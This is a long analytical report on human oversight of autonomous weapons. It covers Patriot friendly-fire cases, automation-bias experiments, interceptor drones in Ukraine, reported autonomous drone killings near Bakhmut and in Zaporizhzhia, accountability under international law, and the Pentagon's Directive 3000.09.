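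Friendly fire still happens. In December 2024, an American warship mistook a US Navy jet for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. On 1 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait, without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that many people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while sources for The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The incident is therefore poor evidence about Patriot, despite the magazine's headline.

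### People also misidentify targets by themselves

Leaving the decision to people would not have been a safe alternative. In 1988 the American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, which was fighting Iranian boats and expected an air attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

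The F-16 pilot near Najaf also attacked a friendly battery by mistake. The Ranger platoon that Ramos led in Afghanistan was not using AI when it fired on the wrong location after twenty hours of fighting. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, but the sky over Kuwait in 2003 was so crowded that both the software and the people made errors.

A fair test would compare people alone, machines alone and people with machines on the same task. Real incidents can't provide this comparison because they usually come to light only when something has gone wrong, so cases where a crew correctly ignored a bad label are mostly missing.

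### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with parts of the picture hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

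Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have matched the first answer about half the time, giving participants no reason to switch. When the advice contradicted them, they must have switched much more than 23 percent of the time.

When given AI advice, people least familiar with AI switched answers 19 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people with some familiarity and 22 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introductory course could therefore lead operators to trust the system more without teaching them when it fails.

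Some of the switching was probably sensible, though, because participants did barely better than chance and had good reason to listen to advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, while guessing would give 2.5.

A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), separates good advice from bad. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university.

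| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, with no time limit | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were much less prone to automation bias. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had supposedly been tested extensively. Training may explain this, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, which gave them more reason to trust their own answers, although the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

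The last row of the table may overstate how often people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret these rejections as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 1,560 times, and the study counts 1,592 trials. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, the true rate of rejecting good advice is much lower than 45 percent.

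Neither experiment reproduces the conditions in a Patriot control station. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's label first. Participants were also in no danger, and the cadets finished the survey in about 12 minutes. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The experiments also leave out cases in which people miss a threat because the machine gives no warning.

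Reliable machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct labels is slow to doubt the next one. Exercises could address this by occasionally including false labels.

### One supervisor and 64 launches

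Suppose a base has 64 interceptor drones and needs all of them against one raid. If a supervisor spends 20 seconds on each launch, the reviews take 21 minutes and 20 seconds. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers about 64 kilometres in that time. The base could use more supervisors:

| Time available | Launches one person can review | Supervisors needed for 64 |
|---|---|---|
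| 6 seconds | None | Impossible at 20 seconds each |
| 1 minute | 3 | 22 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 3 |

Reviewing every launch still leaves a risk. If each launch has an independent 1 percent chance of being a mistake even after review, the chance of at least one mistake in all 64 launches is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 percent. To get that chance below 5 percent, the base would need an error rate of no more than about one launch in 1,250.

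Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because missing IFF codes or radar interference can affect many tracks at once. In the extreme case, there is a 1 percent chance that all 64 launches are wrong and a 99 percent chance that none is. The average number of mistakes is the same as with independent errors, but a single fault could cause a disaster. Adding supervisors doesn't help much if they all look at the same faulty data.

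Supervisors can save time by approving launches in groups. Approving all 64 in 20 seconds leaves about a third of a second per target, which is too short to check anything. But software could set aside the tracks that look unusual. If 60 match the raid and four don't, the supervisor could spend 20 seconds approving the 60 as a group and 20 seconds on each of the other four, or 100 seconds in total. However, a friendly aircraft that the software wrongly put in the group of 60 would get almost no attention.

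Limiting automatic fire to a zone where no friendly aircraft should fly leaves fewer things for the system to hit by mistake. If this cut the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one mistake in 64 launches would fall to about 6 percent. But pilots and battery crews need the same map, and a damaged aircraft may have to leave its corridor. Even a pilot who follows the agreed route can fly into a Patriot's field of fire, as the Tornado's pilot did.

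A time limit on automatic fire protects aircraft that arrive after permission was given. If permission lasts ten minutes, the system cannot fire automatically at a helicopter that arrives half an hour later unless someone has renewed it. Renewal also makes the supervisor check the sky again, but a supervisor who has to press a button every thirty seconds will soon do it without looking.

### Ukraine's interceptor drones

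Russia sends hundreds of attack drones at Ukraine in a night, many of them Shaheds. Ukraine can't afford a Patriot missile for each, so it has turned to small drones that chase them. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that the country made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, that more than 60 percent of missions succeed, and that destroying a Shahed this way costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as using a Western missile. At a success rate of 60 percent, stopping 64 drones would take about 107 launches. The official figures come from a government that wants foreign money for the programme, and the council doesn't explain what counts as a mission.

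Drone interceptors differ in how much they automate. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) describes the Sting, a fast first-person-view drone that a pilot has to steer during the chase, and the Octopus, a joint project with Britain that uses image recognition.

*Next-generation interceptors*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in June 2026, describes a system that automates 95 percent of the work from launch to impact. The operator watches the tracks, picks a target and orders the attack. The drone flies to the target, identifies it and hits it. The developer, MaXon Systems, went from prototype to combat in less than a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones*. That is fast, but the system's use in combat near Kharkiv does not show that ordinary units have it in large numbers.

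This arrangement has a human in the loop, because a person chooses each target. That choice is the most important decision and falls within the 5 percent left to people, so the percentage is a poor measure of human control. But in a raid of several hundred drones, commanders will want to speed up that choice too.

The case for letting them do so is stronger in air defence than in attacks on the ground. Most objects that look like a Shahed have no people in them, and an interceptor's warhead is small. But Ukraine sends helicopters and light aircraft to hunt Shaheds, so friendly crews may be flying in the same airspace. An interceptor that misses can also fall on a town.

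The time an operator has to check a target depends heavily on the target. Against a slow Shahed that radar picks up 60 kilometres away, an operator may have 20 minutes. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A person can't check a target properly in six seconds, so someone has to decide beforehand what the crew or the machine may shoot at, and where.

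### One operator for many vehicles

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition to find software that lets one operator direct not only interceptors but a mixed fleet across air, land and sea. The difficulty of controlling a mixed fleet had slowed Replicator, whose drones came with separate controls. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries the department's November announcement that the programme had advanced, but the results are not yet public.

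Max Strasiser, one of the leaders of Project Agincourt, says that the software "places the operator at the center" and cuts workload. It may well do both if it takes over jobs such as planning routes and watching batteries. The announcement leaves out how many vehicles one person would control and whether that person would have to approve each attack. An operator might easily supervise five scouting drones, but with 64 armed ones would face the same queue as the supervisor of 64 interceptors, and the drones might be attacking several kinds of target at once.

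Companies in such a competition have a reason to advertise a high number of vehicles per operator, but an operator who can move 50 drones might be able to supervise only five attacks properly. The Pentagon should therefore also measure how many wrong targets the operator catches as the number of vehicles rises.

### When a veto is real

A supervisor's veto is real if the supervisor can notice a mistake, has time to act, has a control that still works, and is free to refuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and could have held its fire, but it had poor information and training that discouraged waiting. Its veto was mostly nominal, even though a person probably ordered the launch. The officer who gave the order on 2 April seems to have believed there was still a decision to make, but the automatic setting had already removed it. An army board wanted to reprimand that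 officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and it does seem harsh to blame someone for not correcting, in a few seconds, a situation that the system's design had made so confusing.

Defenders have a better chance of a real veto over an interception when the target is a slow drone rather than a missile. An interceptor may take minutes to reach a Shahed, so an operator with a working radio link can call it off long after launch. That decision is easier if the interceptor can be reused. The Alexa Spatium, a new Ukrainian jet interceptor, has a remote-control link and can fly back for another launch if it doesn't attack, according to hromadske's *Ukraine adds first domestically made jet-powered drone interceptor to defense arsenal*.

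For the fastest threats, people make their only real decision before the attack, when they set the zone, the kinds of target and the time limit. This can be responsible if they know what else will be in the sky. But it is misleading to claim that a supervisor with six seconds to act also checks each shot.

Armed forces could test any of these arrangements cheaply in an exercise. The organisers could add a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder to a raid of 64 drones, without warning the supervisor, and repeat this with different crews. If most crews shoot it down, the supervisor's veto is nominal, even if the manual requires human control.

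## Two attacks in which drones chose the final target

The Patriot crews of 2003 had at least a few seconds to stop a missile. In two attacks that became public in 2026, nobody could intervene after launch, because the drones had no radio link to an operator. In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, ten drones reportedly searched a stretch of the front by themselves and killed two Russian soldiers. In the city of Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone with software for recognising gas tanks crashed near a petrol station and killed three civilians. People still made important decisions in both attacks, though journalists have called each one a first.

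### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported the Ukrainian test in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now runs a drone company. In his account, as summarised in Holovne v Ukraini's *No operator and no communication*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a set section of the front, then switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever their software identified as a target. Pilots flew other drones there afterwards to check and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

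The only source for this account is Kokhanovskyy, who was not there. He said that a military unit had carried out the test, so the details must have come from someone else. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions. The drones sent back no video of the attack, and the piloted drones that came later could not show what had killed the soldiers. It might have been artillery or an ordinary drone.

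Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to change its rule against fully autonomous targeting. But if he had invented the story to help his business, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and would not have added that the army never used the system more widely. The account is plausible, and Small Wars Journal rightly introduces it with "if true".

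The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said "about two years ago", which points to mid-2024, and both Tom's Hardware and Niles give that year. But he also said the test took place during counteroffensive operations, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Operations in Bakhmut Have Kept Russian Reserves Away from the South*. Ukrainian troops also made smaller counterattacks between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in May 2024, according to a Euromaidan Press report reposted in JL's *Ukrainian Counterattacks At Bakhmut Disrupt Russian Plans, Retake Trenches* (2024). Those counterattacks would fit both parts of his description, so 2024 is more likely.

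Even if the account is true, it gives little idea of how well the drones worked. Nobody has said how many of the ten hit anything, and several may have struck the same target. An academic who spoke to New Scientist nevertheless thought the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop was more effective militarily.

Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military flight instructor, describes the Terminator mode a little differently from Kokhanovskyy, in whose account the unit planned the switch before launch. Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian, in *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, that the mode is software that takes over when a drone loses contact. That would make it a fallback, which enemy jamming could trigger. Svitan also said that the mode poses no risk to friendly troops, because by then the drone is too far away to fly back. This assumes that the drone is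 on course. If it drifts while its satellite navigation is jammed, it could begin its search over Ukrainian trenches.

The unit still chose the place, the time and the number of drones. The journalist Craig Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the human no longer decides whether to attack a particular person, but decides that anything the machine identifies "inside this box may be attacked". Smith adds that this is easier to justify on an empty stretch of front than in a city, because a commander can assume that anyone moving there is hostile. That assumption is sometimes wrong. The quadcopters, flying at 60 kilometres an hour, would have needed three to five minutes to arrive, long enough for a medic to reach a wounded soldier. The law protects medics, as well as soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Kokhanovskyy's description, "Everything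 it sees will be killed", includes all of them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. That day, the head of the regional administration said a drone had hit the station's grounds, according to Holovne v Ukraini. Seven weeks later, The New York Times published a fuller account based on information from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who had examined the wreckage. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

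The investigators concluded that the drone was built to choose its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons, which vary in strength.

| What the investigators reported | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no antenna | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
| About six drones flying together, none sending radio signals | The whole group flew without pilots | How each drone found its target |
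| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots | The drone could analyse video on board | Whether it used the computer for navigation, targeting or both |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | It found its way by comparing the ground with the pictures | Who or what chose the target at the end of the route |
| Readable code listing types of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The drone could pick its own point of impact | Whether it had picked one before it crashed |

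The code is the most important item, because the others would also be consistent with a drone that simply flies to a point on a map. The investigators could read it because the computer was not encrypted. But the investigators work for one side in the war, and the journalists did not see all the evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the journalists two other Molniyas, each containing an Nvidia computer, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

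Before the attack, Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal had also quoted the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov on 3 July as saying that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers over Zaporizhzhia. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that Russia was flying drones of this kind there, but less certain what this one was doing in its last seconds.

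The three people seem to have died because the drone flew badly and hit a building on the way to its target. Nobody has suggested that the software mistook them for a propane tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) also says that the drone exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or noticed the people below and turned away. But if a pilot had gone on to hit the propane tanks, which were at a city petrol station, the explosion could have killed more people.

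### Did people choose the station?

Zaporizhzhia's air defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, told The New York Times that "Machines are making decisions to strike." How far that is true depends on what the operators chose before launch. If they chose this petrol station, the drone selected only which part of it to hit. If they set the drone to search the city for gas tanks, it also selected the place, and therefore which people were put in danger.

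According to the fullest accounts, people chose the station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station and that it selected a target by itself during the final stretch. Tom's Hardware also says that they launched it towards the station. Meduza describes a similar usual method, in which an operator programs a particular destination and the drone looks for something like a propane tank once it gets close.

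Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) gives a different impression in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But according to the same article, they had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, which is compatible with the other accounts. All of these accounts depend on the same newspaper investigation, which relies on what Ukrainian experts worked out from the wreckage. No Russian order or mission plan has come to light.

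Russia hit a petrol station in the city again three days later, killing one person, according to the Ukrainian site DSnews. The second strike suggests that someone was deliberately choosing petrol stations, but drones searching the city for gas tanks might have produced the same pattern.

People probably chose the building and left software to choose the tank. This resembles LUCAS, the American drone whose planners pick a location before launch, more than it resembles the Bakhmut test. A human was in the loop at takeoff if the station counts as the target, but out of the loop if the tank does. "Fully autonomous", the description in several headlines, is accurate for the flight, because nobody could intervene, but it exaggerates the machine's role in deciding where to attack.

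An operator could easily remove the difference by giving the drone a route over a whole district, where the same software would pick a tank from whatever the drone passed.

### A weapon made from ordinary parts

The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and companies use it to give robots and cameras computer vision. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but can't track what resellers do with it. Ukrainian military intelligence found another in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. According to The Insider, markings on the module showed it was made in March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. A part this small and common is very hard to keep from a country willing to buy through middlemen.

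Russia added the computer to the Molniya, a drone that its factories were already building in quantity. AI-guided test flights reportedly began in May 2026, after months of trials with other self-targeting drones, and by early July Beskrestnov was describing mass use. Going from test flights to routine attacks in about two months is fast, even compared with Ukraine's terminal guidance modules. Nobody has published a count of the autonomous Molniyas, so "mass use" could mean dozens of drones or thousands.

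The speed probably reduced the drones' quality. Several failed to explode and landed largely intact, which let Ukraine recover their computers, and one flew into an apartment building. Russia could accept such failures because each drone was cheap and the people below were not Russian. An army held accountable for accidents over a foreign city would presumably have tested for longer.

Radio-silent drones also give people on the ground less warning. Many Ukrainian drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, and 24 Kanal reported that these detectors don't work on this version of the Molniya.

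Smith argues that moving from terminal guidance to a weapon that chooses targets in a fixed area is now "more a doctrinal decision than an engineering breakthrough". This is right for a crude weapon, because Ukrainian companies already have similar computers and the defence ministry's combat footage to train on. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing software in occupied Crimea that selects targets by itself. Telling a soldier from a medic is still an unsolved engineering problem, so a commander who fields such a weapon has decided to tolerate its errors.

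### Why "first" depends on the definition

Some weapons have long killed without a person choosing the victim. A mine explodes under whoever sets it off. The Israeli Harpy, which seeks out enemy radars, has been in service since the 1990s, but it rarely appears in lists of AI killings because it follows a radio signal and attacks equipment, although a radar may have a crew beside it.

The best-known earlier claim comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. It named the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with a warhead, as one of the autonomous weapons, and wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating without that link, or how it knew whether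 the link was in use. STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator has to approve the attack.

| Weapon | What people chose | What the machine chose | Evidence of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | An area, and radars as the type of target | Which radar to hit | Designed to destroy equipment; crews may be nearby |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | The UN panel reported no specific death in autonomous mode |
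| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, probably 2024 | A section of the front | Which people and vehicles to hit | One drone maker's second-hand account |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A petrol station, by the fullest accounts | Which tank to hit | Three named victims; Ukrainian wreckage reports |

CNN Brasil's headline summary called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first time an AI-operated device had killed people, which is too broad if the Bakhmut account is true. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider these the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop", which is true only if choosing the station doesn't count as choosing the target.

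The Bakhmut attack is closer to being the first known case of AI choosing the people it killed, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Manufacturers' descriptions are little help because they often overstate what a weapon can do. The Institute for the Study of War notes that in early 2024 Western experts questioned how autonomous Russia's Lancet-3 was and whether it could recognise objects reliably.

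### Who answers for the deaths

Critics of autonomous weapons have warned for years that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz applies this to Zaporizhzhia and asks, "Who intended those deaths?" International criminal law generally requires intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Neither may be true of a commander who launches a drone that picks its own target while out of contact. The drone can't stand trial, and the programmer may have known nothing about the mission.

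The standard reply, which the legal scholar Michael Schmitt set out in 2013, is that whoever decides to use a weapon remains responsible for that decision. The person who launches it must know what it is likely to do in that place and take the precautions the law requires for any attack. Similarly, an artillery officer who shells a building is responsible for the attack even without knowing the names of the people inside.

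On The Insider's account, the reply is much more convincing for Zaporizhzhia. If the operators chose the petrol station, they chose to attack a normally civilian site in a city. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. Russia might argue that the station supplied army vehicles. A court would then have to consider what the operators knew and how many civilian deaths they expected, but not which tank the software would have picked.

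The three deaths are harder to prosecute than the decision to attack. The drone crashed short of the station, and its operators surely did not mean it to hit an apartment building, so the International Criminal Court might find no intent to kill these people. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. Sending a barely tested drone low over a large city, with no way to call it back, looks reckless by any ordinary standard.

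If the operators had instead chosen only a type of target, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument would be stronger, since nobody would have picked the station. Even so, anyone who releases a drone to search for gas tanks in a city knows that it will find them near homes and shops. The law already prohibits attacks not aimed at a specific military target, so the person launching the drone would be breaking the law.

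If a careful commander tests a program for recognising military trucks and sends a drone running it to an area that scouts believe is empty, but the drone destroys an ambulance, probably nobody has committed a crime. This can also happen when people are in control. After a Patriot missile crew killed two British airmen in 2003, US Central Command found no negligence. A state can still owe compensation for what its forces did, because its responsibility doesn't depend on any one person's intent.

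Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more convincing in arguing that when a drone flies without a link, it may be impossible to check afterwards what it saw or attacked. After the Bakhmut test, for example, nobody can say whether the ten drones passed over a medic or hit a man with his hands up. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, investigators recovered the terrain pictures and the list of target types, which is more than they would have learned from a human pilot's memory. Russia could prevent such a recovery next time simply by encrypting the computer.

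Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these systems to be liable. Liability makes sense for whoever wrote and trained the targeting software, because they knew what it was for. It would be hard to apply to Nvidia, because its module reached the drone through resellers and has thousands of harmless uses.

For the families in Zaporizhzhia, the main obstacle is probably a practical one rather than a gap in the law. Nobody has publicly identified the people who programmed the route, and Russia is unlikely to hand them over. The same is true of the crews who fire ordinary missiles at Ukrainian cities.

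## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its dispute with Anthropic

If an American company built drones like the ones Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve them twice, before full development and again before any unit used them in combat. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets this requirement. The directive dates from 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. It does not forbid autonomous weapons or, contrary to a common belief, require a human in the loop. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to remove limits stricter than the directive's from its contracts, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security.

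### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the ordinary way, as one that selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls operator-supervised. These must be designed to let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

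A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator can also select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A drone instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because that instruction is too broad to count as selecting a target.

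| Example | Who selects the target | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that its pilot has locked onto a truck | The pilot | Semi-autonomous, even if jamming then cuts the link | Not needed |
| A missile defence battery in automatic mode, with a crew watching | The computer | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed for defending a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attack |
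| A drone that searches an area alone for vehicles | The drone | Autonomous | Needed before development and before fielding |

The Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia would be semi-autonomous if its target was the petrol station, and autonomous if its target was whichever propane tank the software found.

A weapon that can either leave the choice of targets to people or select them itself needs the same approval as a fully autonomous one. A drone whose pilots normally choose every target would still need that approval if it had a search mode that took over when the radio failed. Commanders also can't modify a weapon in the field to select targets itself unless it has approval or falls under an exception.

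The directive does not cover several kinds of weapon, including mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand through a wire. Fibre-optic attack drones would probably belong in that last group.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". Exercising judgment can mean approving each strike, as a pilot might, or deciding where and for how long an autonomous weapon may search, as a commander might.

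Even the Pentagon repeats the mistake. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That can't be right, because the directive sets up a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. In 2023, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

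Some of the other requirements are more definite. A weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The controls have to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the machine will take by itself. This requirement should prevent the kind of confusion that occurred in 2003, when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to get ready without realising that the computer would then fire.

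### From design to fielding

A weapon that needs senior approval goes through these steps:

1. The armed service developing it decides whether any exception applies. A working group of officials and lawyers can advise.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it allows human judgment, limits the attack in time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
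3. The developers test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research under secretary, and the three officials check the results. They have to confirm that operators have adequate training, that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor the weapon in use. They also need a completed legal review.
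5. After fielding, engineers test any further changes. A new version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review for most programmes, so a company can do a lot of early work before it needs permission. The directive also counts only operational use as fielding, not exercises or experiments.

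The directive exempts four kinds of weapons from senior approval. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle shot by shot. The third extends this to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

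Both defensive exceptions apply only to weapons that target equipment. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would need approval from all the senior officials, even with a supervisor watching. A battery of 64 interceptor drones protecting a base would not need that approval, even if the drones were stationed away from the base.

The deputy secretary can waive senior approval in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the officials involved requests it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to publish it. Even with a waiver or an exception, developers must still complete testing, legal review and operator training. The testing rules apply whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, so a fast-track programme can't legitimately skip them.

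### Whether the rules slow fielding

No public figure exists for how many weapons have gone through senior review or how long a review takes. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The review may therefore have delayed several secret programmes or hardly been used.

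The directive probably didn't delay the Replicator drones that the Pentagon has named or the small attack drones it is buying through competitions, because people choose these drones' targets and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. Late funding and small factories explain Replicator's missing deliveries much better.

The directive may have slowed work in a less visible way, because a company that can't tell whether its drone needs senior approval might leave out the autonomous mode. Lawfare wrote that the original version's lack of clarity had "cast a shadow" over the development of new technology. The 2023 update added a flowchart to help with this and lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

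Repeat reviews could become a bigger problem in a long war. Suppose an enemy changes its decoys every eight weeks, and a drone maker needs two weeks to retrain its targeting software. The new software is useful for six weeks before the decoys change again. If approval takes another four weeks, it is useful for only two. Officials could avoid most of this delay by approving a range of changes in advance, which the directive seems to allow. But the broader the approval, the more they rely on testers to notice when a small change has made the weapon dangerous.

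The first argument for keeping the directive largely as it is is that it blocks little. Most of the weapons the forces are buying fall under an exception, and officials can approve the others. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Defense One reports a growing worry in Congress that the directive is "completely unequipped" for thousands of drones at once. The article's reason is that nobody could keep a human in the loop for so many, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. A better objection is that "appropriate" human judgment is too vague a standard for a commander to work out whether one person may supervise five armed drones or 500. The senior officials also review one weapon system at a time. Five types of drone could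 each pass and then behave unexpectedly when shared software coordinates them. The directive requires tests for unexpected behaviour, but they would have to cover the whole group to catch this problem.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program like Maven can fall outside it. CSIS proposes bringing Maven in by counting targeting software as a weapon, but this might change less than it seems. Maven would count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from senior review as long as a person picks each target. It would have to meet the directive's rules on testing and clear controls, which would be a worthwhile improvement.

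### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest available. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it.

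The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for using more commercial and open-source AI. According to Small Wars Journal, it also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for some of its rules, including a ban on unauthorized surveillance.

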